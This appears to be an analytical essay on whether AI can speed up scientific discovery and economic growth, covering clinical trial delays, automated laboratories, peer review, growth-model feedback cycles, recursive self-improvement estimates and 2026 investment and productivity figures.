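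She also cites a study of how trial length affects investment. US regulators usually accept short-term surrogate endpoints for blood cancers, but do so in only about half of approvals for solid tumours. Blood cancers attracted 112% more private research spending than solid tumours. The study estimated that getting a treatment to market a year sooner increases research investment by 7% to 23%. So slow trials also affect which drugs companies try to invent. If AI makes molecules easier to design but leaves trials unchanged, companies will probably favour diseases with quick endpoints and continue to neglect ageing.

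Teslo also makes a weaker argument, based on the long fall in new drugs per dollar of research, which Bloom and colleagues also found. She takes the fall as evidence that better scientific tools alone don't speed up medicine, but it could also mean that the easiest drugs are already on the market, in which case better researchers would help. The fall also seems to have eased in the last decade, partly because genetics has helped companies choose drugs that work, and partly because they have moved toward cancers and rare diseases, where approval is often easier.

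Some of the delay comes from rules that governments could change. In Australia, an ethics committee approves most early trials, and the company only has to notify the national regulator. In the United States, both an ethics board and the federal regulator normally review a drug before anyone takes it. People in the industry told Teslo informally that Australian trials start about twice as fast. Early trials are especially important because they provide the human data that AI models lack.

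### Amodei's forecast

In *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei (2024) accepts many of these limits but still expects powerful AI to bring 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine within 5 to 10 years. He counts those 5 to 10 years from when AI is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields and can run as millions of copies that work for days or weeks without help.

Amodei argues that intelligence needs other things to be useful, just as an air force needs planes as well as pilots. He says AI can be limited by the speed of the physical world, missing data, the complexity of some systems, human rules and habits, and the laws of physics. Particle physicists, for example, lack the data to choose between their many clever theories. He thinks AI will find ways round some of these limits over time, such as by inventing a cell test to replace an animal test.

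Amodei bases his optimism on the history of biology. He estimates that about one major discovery a year, usually a new tool for measuring or changing living things, drives more than half of all progress in biology. The same few people often make several of these discoveries, which suggests that skill matters more than luck or long experiments. Some also come surprisingly late. Biologists had known about CRISPR, part of a bacterial defence system, since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realize they could use it to edit genes. Amodei thinks a much larger number of capable researchers could make such discoveries at least ten times as fast.

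This supports the idea that intelligence is often scarce in basic biology. But we notice the discoveries that scientists could have made earlier, and we can't easily count those that had to wait for an experiment. Amodei allows for such delays and doubts that AI could make 100 years of progress in one year, because too many experiments would have to work the first time.

Smith thinks many trials are slow because most drugs barely work, so doctors need huge studies to detect the benefit. He says drugs that work very well get through trials faster, and cites the COVID-19 vaccines, which regulators approved in nine months. For AI-designed drugs, he expects delays of about a year from start to finish and "a few tries" before one succeeds.

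The Covid-19 vaccines were tested and approved under unusually favourable conditions. Governments paid much of the cost and treated approval as an emergency. The virus was also spreading so fast that the trials soon recorded enough infections to show whether the vaccines worked. A drug meant to prevent dementia in healthy 50-year-olds would take much longer to test, however well it worked.

Amodei's forecast for new treatments therefore depends heavily on the length of trials. A decade has room for ten one-year attempts in a row, each building on the last, but only one seven-year attempt. Companies can run many trials at once, but they can't use the results to design the next drug until they have them. Even if Amodei is right about laboratory discoveries, his forecast for cures could be a decade or more too early.

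This problem affects Smith's argument less because he allows a few decades. Thirty years is enough time for four seven-year attempts in sequence, and for governments to change some rules. He also forecasts a golden age of discovery, which could start well before patients benefit.

### Automated laboratories

Robots could shorten the wait for experiments other than clinical trials. A person works about 40 of the 168 hours in a week, so a robot that never stops could do up to 4.2 times as much at the same speed. It can also handle hundreds of samples at once. Robots would help most with experiments that are slow because someone has to do them by hand.

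Testing more samples at once doesn't shorten each experiment. If cells need two weeks to grow in each of five rounds, and each round depends on the previous one, the project takes at least ten weeks, whether the laboratory tests ten samples per round or ten thousand. Testing more samples might reduce the number of rounds, though, since a good candidate is more likely to turn up early.

James Zou, who studies AI in biomedicine at Stanford University, told Hall that automated laboratories so far mostly run certain chemistry experiments, and that experiments on animals are much harder to automate. Automated laboratories are also expensive. Google DeepMind reports that the US National Science Foundation is putting $100 million into a network of them. That is a modest sum compared with the cost of a single osteoporosis trial.

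*Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) describes experiments as services that AI agents can order much as they run a program. According to the paper, fields will probably speed up at different rates depending on how far they can automate checking. Until checking is automated, experts who know from experience what works in a laboratory could remove weak proposals before anyone spends money testing them. Google DeepMind also suggests that public research centres rent out bench space. That could help quickly because the equipment already exists, but many scientists struggle to get time on it.

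### Checking papers

Scientists also have to check one another's work. Smith himself said in 2026 that AI is better at generating results than at verifying them. Journals and funding agencies rely on peer review, in which other experts judge papers and proposals. AI makes both quicker to write, and Google DeepMind warns that this is making it harder for reviewers to find errors and identify important work.

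Reviewers also used to see a confused, badly written proposal as a sign of a confused project, but AI can now make a weak idea read well. An AI agent can study a funder's criteria and recent winners and write a proposal to match, so it shows less of the scientist's own thinking.

If this continues, scientists could publish more papers without making faster progress, because readers have limited attention, as Chu and Evans argued about crowded fields. About half of the scientists surveyed by Codreanu and colleagues said AI encouraged them to pursue safer projects, although most also said it had made research in their field more ambitious. More papers without faster progress would still look like a boom in publication counts, which is a good reason to judge Smith's forecast by another measure.

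One reply is that academic incentives are at fault, because universities and funders already rewarded people for publishing more papers before AI made papers easier to write. Simple arithmetic supports this. Suppose a scientist uses AI to write six papers a year instead of two. Each paper goes to three journals before one accepts it, each journal uses two reviewers, and each review takes six hours. Reviewers then spend 216 hours a year on this scientist's papers instead of 72. But saving nearly seven hours a week gives the scientist about 300 extra hours a year, more than enough to do the additional 144 hours of reviewing in return.

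Scientists as a group might have enough time to check the extra papers, but they have little reason to do it. Reviewing is usually unpaid and anonymous, while publications bring jobs and grants. This reply is right about why too few papers get checked, but it supports Smith's forecast only if someone changes those incentives.

AI could do part of the reviewing. Google DeepMind suggests starting with objective tasks such as finding errors, and letting reviewers see the evidence behind each objection. Many organizations still ban AI from reviewing, although reviewers often use it in secret. An AI reviewer that only reads a paper can't tell whether the measurements were carefully invented, or whether another laboratory would get the same result. Someone has to repeat the experiment to find out, which takes up the same scarce laboratory time.

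Funders are also trying to rely less on written proposals. Britain's Medical Research Council has brought back interviews for shortlisted applicants, and others suggest giving more weight to a scientist's track record. Both could make it harder for a polished but empty proposal to win, but they can also favour experienced scientists over newcomers. Cui and colleagues found that scientists' papers tend to become less disruptive as their careers go on.

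## The economic cycle from discoveries to growth to more AI researchers

Larger trials, automated laboratories and data centers all cost money, and Smith expects scientific advances to generate some of it. He describes a self-reinforcing cycle in which these advances raise GDP, and a higher GDP leaves more to invest. Part of that investment can go into chips and data centers to run more AI agents, which make more discoveries. For example, a cheaper battery saves its users money, and some of the savings can pay for agents that look for further improvements to batteries.

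Human researchers could support only a weak version of this cycle, because their pay rises with everyone else's. If better technology doubles output per person, a country can spend twice as much on research, but each researcher also costs about twice as much, so it can't hire more of them. The price of computing doesn't follow wages, so a country that gets twice as rich can run at least twice as many AI agents.

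### When the cycle speeds itself up

Suppose 1% better technology brings about θ% (theta) more effective researchers, so that S rises in proportion to A^θ. The idea production function then becomes:

growth of A = constant × A^(λθ − β)

Better technology now both pays for more researchers, which adds λθ to the exponent, and makes the next discovery harder, which subtracts β. Growth keeps speeding up by itself only if λθ is greater than β. If the two are equal, growth stays constant, and if λθ is smaller, growth slows down.

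In the 2020 version of their paper, Bloom and colleagues put β at 3.1 for the American economy (the 3.4 comes from the 2017 version). If λ is 1, θ then has to exceed 3.1, which means that each doubling of technology has to bring more than 8.6 times as many researchers. If duplicated work lowers λ to 0.5, θ has to exceed 6.2, and each doubling has to bring more than 73 times as many.

Part of θ comes from economic growth. If a country spends a fixed share of its output on agents, their number grows in proportion to output. Better technology raises output directly, and the richer country then invests in more machines and buildings, which raises output again. In the standard growth model, 1% better technology eventually raises output by 1% divided by labour's share of national income. With a labour share of two-thirds, that gives a θ of 1.5, about half of what the cycle needs.

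Economic growth contributes more to θ if machines take over more of the work. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) describes an extreme scenario in which labour's share falls from 60% to 45% by 2030. At 45%, economic growth would contribute about 2.2. The share would have to fall below about a third for growth alone to bring θ to 3.1.

The rest has to come from running more agents for the same money, which cheaper chips allow. Chips are a promising case because their β is only about 0.2. If agents did all chip research, with a fixed budget for running them, doubling the chips' performance would double the number of agents and make further progress only about 15% harder. Chip progress would then accelerate even if λ were as low as a third. But agents can't yet do all chip research, much of which requires factories and tests on real silicon, and β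 may rise as chips approach physical limits.

Better algorithms also let the same chips run more agents, or more capable ones. Wu and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed to train a model to a given level of ability falls each year to about a third of what it was the year before. That progress comes from AI research, and a new drug or battery contributes almost nothing to it. So θ depends on what the agents study. It could be well above 3.1 if they mostly improve chips and AI, and may stay near 1.5 if they mostly work on diseases and materials, where people want a golden age of science.

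### How a real cycle can still fade

Suppose θ is 1.5 and agents improve technology by 10%. Output eventually rises by about 15%, which pays for 15% more agents. Because ideas get harder to find, the extra agents improve technology by only another 4.8%. The next round adds 2.3% and the one after that 1.1%. The gains keep shrinking toward zero, and all the rounds together come to about 19%, almost double the original gain.

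The cycle would also amplify the effect of the permanent tenfold increase in researchers. With a β of 3.1 and no duplicated work (λ = 1), the increase eventually makes technology 2.1 times better without the cycle and 4.2 times better with it. If λ is 0.5, the cycle raises the gain only from 1.45 times to 1.6 times. Smith can therefore be right that the cycle exists and reinforces itself, even if it never leads to runaway growth.

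The time each round takes also matters. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) shows that growth can't reach infinity in a finite time unless the time per round rapidly shrinks towards zero. Growth can still be faster than exponential even if it doesn't. In Smith's cycle, one round includes turning a discovery into a product, selling it and building a data center. If that takes ten years, there is only time for three rounds in thirty years. Three rounds are enough to get most of the 19% in the example, but far too few for an explosion.

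### Jones, Acemoglu and the weak links

Economists disagree about AI and growth partly because they disagree about whether AI will change how people produce ideas. Agrawal and colleagues contrast Charles Jones with Daron Acemoglu. In 2024 Jones wrote that AI might "begin innovating itself", in which case the number and quality of human researchers might no longer limit growth. He mentioned the possibility of a singularity, and used a hypothetical rise in growth to perhaps 10% a year to work out how much danger from AI people should accept in return.

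In the same year, Acemoglu estimated that AI would raise total factor productivity by at most 0.55% and GDP by at most 0.90% in total over ten years. The productivity gain amounts to about half a year of ordinary growth.

Acemoglu's estimate covers AI taking over existing tasks in the production of goods and services. He left out changes to science because large ones "do not seem likely within the 10-year time frame". His figures aren't evidence against Smith's cycle, because he assumed it wouldn't matter before 2034. The mathematical results of 2026 make that assumption look much less safe about scientific discovery, but it could still be right about GDP, because the discoveries would also have to reach customers by then.

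Charles Jones has since moved some way towards Acemoglu's view. In *AI与我们的经济未来* (2026), the Chinese translation of an article for the *Journal of Economic Perspectives*, he compares the economy to a chain that is only as strong as its weakest link. Fast machines do some tasks, but people, who improve slowly, still do the others, and those tasks limit total output. American output per person has grown by about 2% a year for 150 years, as electricity, semiconductors and the internet arrived.

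The effect on growth can be small. In a model by Jones and Christopher Tonetti, which Agrawal and colleagues summarize, AI raises output only 4% above its usual path after 20 years and 19% after 40. Even if machines did all cognitive work infinitely well, output would rise by only 50% (1 / (2/3) = 1.5), because cognitive work makes up about a third of GDP and the other two-thirds would still take as much effort as before.

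If this is right, Smith's cycle will barely start within the few decades he considers. An economy that is 4% larger can pay for 4% more agents if the share it spends on them stays fixed. Science could still have a golden age, but it would need other funding. Jones expects a slow start rather than a permanent limit, and thinks growth could exceed 5% a year once AI has automated nearly all the weak links.

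Jones began paid work for Anthropic on 30 June 2026. The company approached him after the article had reached the proof stage, so the job can't explain what he wrote there. He was already working for Anthropic when its research institute published *Economic Scenarios*, a paper he wrote with Korinek and others, in September. In the paper's modest scenario, AI adds less than half a percentage point to growth by 2030, while in the extreme one growth reaches 15% a year. The gap depends largely on how much cognitive work AI does, which is almost half of today's total in the extreme scenario. The median American in a survey for the paper gave answers consistent with a middle scenario, in which AI raises GDP by 8% by 2030.

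### Models with explosive growth

Other economists model similar feedback loops and get much faster growth. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) includes both Smith's economic cycle and a technological loop in which progress in one area of research speeds up others. In a simple simulation, automating software research completely and other sectors by only 5% makes growth infinite within six years.

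The low β of chips helps to explain how this can happen, because a sector where ideas stay easy to find can provide more and more computing for sectors where ideas get harder to find. Davidson and colleagues also find that bottlenecks don't prevent the explosion if automation spreads fast enough. In *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, a column for World Commerce Review, they write that an intelligence explosion has become "a question of parameters".

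That seems fair, and the speed of automation is probably the most important parameter. The simulation assumes that machines do all software research, but OpenAI's agents still need help with most of their longer tasks. Trammell and Korinek conclude in a review of the economic literature that automating research would accelerate an economic transformation but might not produce one by itself.

Moll and Imas describe five other conditions for double-digit growth. Automation has to spread quickly across the whole economy. People have to keep spending heavily on the things that machines make. Somebody has to be able to buy the extra output, and firms have to invest in producing it. AI-driven cyberattacks mustn't destroy much value. Automated research has to make technology itself grow explosively. If each condition had a 70% chance and they were independent, all five would hold only 17% of the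 time.

Moll and Imas have both bet that US GDP per person will grow by less than 15% in every year through 2033. They also recommend thinking about people's future incomes, not only growth rates. Growth of 4.7% a year doubles income in 15 years, and 16.6% multiplies it by ten in the same time. A cycle that raised growth from 2% to 4.7% would fall far short of the growth in the explosive models, but it would transform most people's lives.

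### AI that improves AI

Most of the debate about an intelligence explosion concerns a narrower loop than Smith's. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) describes this loop, in which AI systems enlarge the effective workforce in AI research, and this workforce builds better AI systems. The loop can run on a fixed stock of chips and doesn't require anyone to cure a disease or sell a new product.

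Naam estimated in September 2026 that this loop would need to be roughly five to ten times stronger to sustain itself. He calls the estimate tentative and uses a model from Wu and colleagues, in which the strength of the loop is a product of three numbers:

strength = return to research × extra research effort per point × points gained from better algorithms

The loop sustains itself if the result is above 1. Wu and colleagues set the return to research at 1, because research effort and the efficiency of algorithms have both roughly tripled each year. Making algorithms about 2.7 times as efficient (2.7 is the base of natural logarithms) adds about 6.5 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which merges many benchmarks into one scale. Each point therefore has to raise research effort by at least 15%, because 0.15 × 6.5 is about 1.

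Wu and colleagues then estimate how much effort has risen. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025. In a later survey, Anthropic's engineers reported that Claude made them four times as productive. That is a compounded gain of about 9% per point, which gives the loop a strength of about 0.56. Wu and colleagues think the engineers' figure is very likely too high.

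Naam puts more weight on the 1.6-fold rise in experiments per researcher at OpenAI. If research effort rose 1.6-fold over the same 16 points, the loop's strength would be about 0.19. The loop would then be about five times too weak, at the lower end of Naam's range. So the disagreement is largely about whether to rely on what engineers say about their productivity or on counts of their experiments, neither of which is a good measure of progress.

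Naam also wrote in September that there was no sign of an acceleration. The best reply is METR's November report, which found that Anthropic's pace had roughly doubled, mostly because of AI.

A loop that is too weak to sustain itself can still speed up progress. If chips and other outside inputs keep growing steadily, a loop of strength 0.5 eventually doubles the pace, while one of strength 0.1 to 0.2 raises it by only 11% to 25%. METR's estimate therefore fits Wu and colleagues' figure better than Naam's. But it doesn't show that the loop can sustain itself, which would require progress to keep accelerating while the company's computing power stayed the same.

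Readers also have reasons to be careful with METR's estimate. Salvaggio (2026) points out in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* that Anthropic commissioned the report and was about to go public at a target valuation of $1.4 trillion. The blogger invertedpassion (2026), who believes a crude form of self-improvement has already begun, also notes in *Making sense of Recursive Self Improvement* that Anthropic benefits if investors see an acceleration.

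Another reply is that the loop may get stronger. *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Eth and Davidson, 2025) argues that a runaway loop is possible once AI has taken over AI research. One way to test this is with Wu and colleagues' model, in which the gain in research effort from each point is the share of research spending that goes on running agents, multiplied by a number between 0.15 and 0.3. That share would have to be between 50% and 100% to reach the 15% threshold.

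That share is rising fast. OpenAI reported in July that the fraction of its research computing used for internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. But laboratories also have to pay for experimental runs, which by one estimate took about 90% of OpenAI's research computing in 2024. Agents could do all the thinking in a laboratory and still account for a minority of its costs. The loop would then probably stay below the threshold.

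*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) treats running more agents and having agents that can do more kinds of work as separate requirements. If agents get cheaper but still can't do certain research tasks, people become the limiting factor and growth slows. For example, if agents can do 90% of the tasks and nothing can replace people in the rest, even unlimited computing would produce at most ten times as much research.

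Smith's wider cycle could still work, because it can add chips. Wu and colleagues show that the strengths of the loops add together. If AI research provides 0.56, the money that better AI brings in has to provide only another 0.44. A single company can supply that money by selling a better model and spending the revenue on more chips. This is much faster than waiting for discoveries to make the whole country richer.

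The narrow loop could also succeed without helping most of science. Wu and colleagues think AI progress is more likely to speed up soon on tasks that are easy to check, such as mathematics and programming, than on all tasks. Models could then keep getting better at improving their own code and proving theorems, while medicine and the economy changed slowly.

### Investment and productivity in 2026

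Companies are spending on the hardware that agents need. By late October, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle had committed to more than $3 trillion in future spending, according to Bloomberg's count in The Next Web's *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion to the AI build-out* (2026). The total spans multiple years and includes leases of up to 30 years, energy and some unrelated items.

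In Smith's cycle, actual growth pays for the computing, but for now expected growth is paying for it, not earnings from scientific discoveries. The building boom has pushed Alphabet and Meta into negative free cash flow, which means they spend more than their businesses bring in. Wu and colleagues note that the specialized AI companies also get most of their budgets from investors who expect future profits.

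The world's stock of AI computing power has also been growing about 3.3-fold a year, far faster than the cycle could support. If an economy grows by 4% a year and the share of output spent on computing stays fixed, it can buy only 4% more computing each year, plus whatever it gains from cheaper chips. Companies make up the difference by spending a larger share of output on AI each year, and that share can't rise forever. Wu and colleagues list the danger that AI research will "run out of GDP" among the best arguments against a lasting acceleration.

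So far, the boom has had a modest effect on the economy. The economist Jason Furman (2026) estimates in *The AI Boom's Two Engines* that building data centers has raised US GDP by about 0.3%, or about 0.6% including the accompanying rise in the stock market. The effect is small because most of the money is spent on imports. The growth also comes from construction and equipment, not from anything the agents have discovered.

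Productivity figures don't show a clear effect either. Output per hour in American businesses outside farming was 2.1% higher in the third quarter than a year earlier, according to the US Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent* (2026). That growth rate is at the low end of its range over the past two years. Furman calls the signs of productivity gains from AI "debatable and not large". Even a jump in output per hour wouldn't prove that technology is improving faster, because workers also produce more when they get more equipment.

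Wu and colleagues cite a survey of more than 5,000 executives in which nine in ten said AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years. On average, the executives expected it to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three.

But weak figures in 2026 are poor evidence against Smith, because discoveries take a long time to affect the figures. A company first has to turn a discovery into a product and get any approval it needs. Customers often wait until their old equipment wears out before they buy the product, and then have to reorganize their work. American factories began to install electric motors in the late nineteenth century, but the large productivity gains came in the 1920s, after owners had redesigned their factories around the motors.

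A simple example shows how long this can take. Suppose a discovery cuts costs by a fifth in an industry that makes up 2% of the economy, raising total productivity by 0.4%. Developing the product takes five years, and adoption then spreads evenly over 15 years. If scientists began making ten such discoveries a year in 2026, the discoveries would add nothing to productivity growth in 2030, about 1.3 percentage points in 2036, and 4 points in 2046, 20 years after the golden age of discovery began.

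The same delay postpones the profits that could pay for more agents. Companies can't pay for the data centers of the late 2020s with profits from discoveries that won't reach most customers until the 2040s. Until then, they have to sell AI for other kinds of work or persuade investors to keep waiting.
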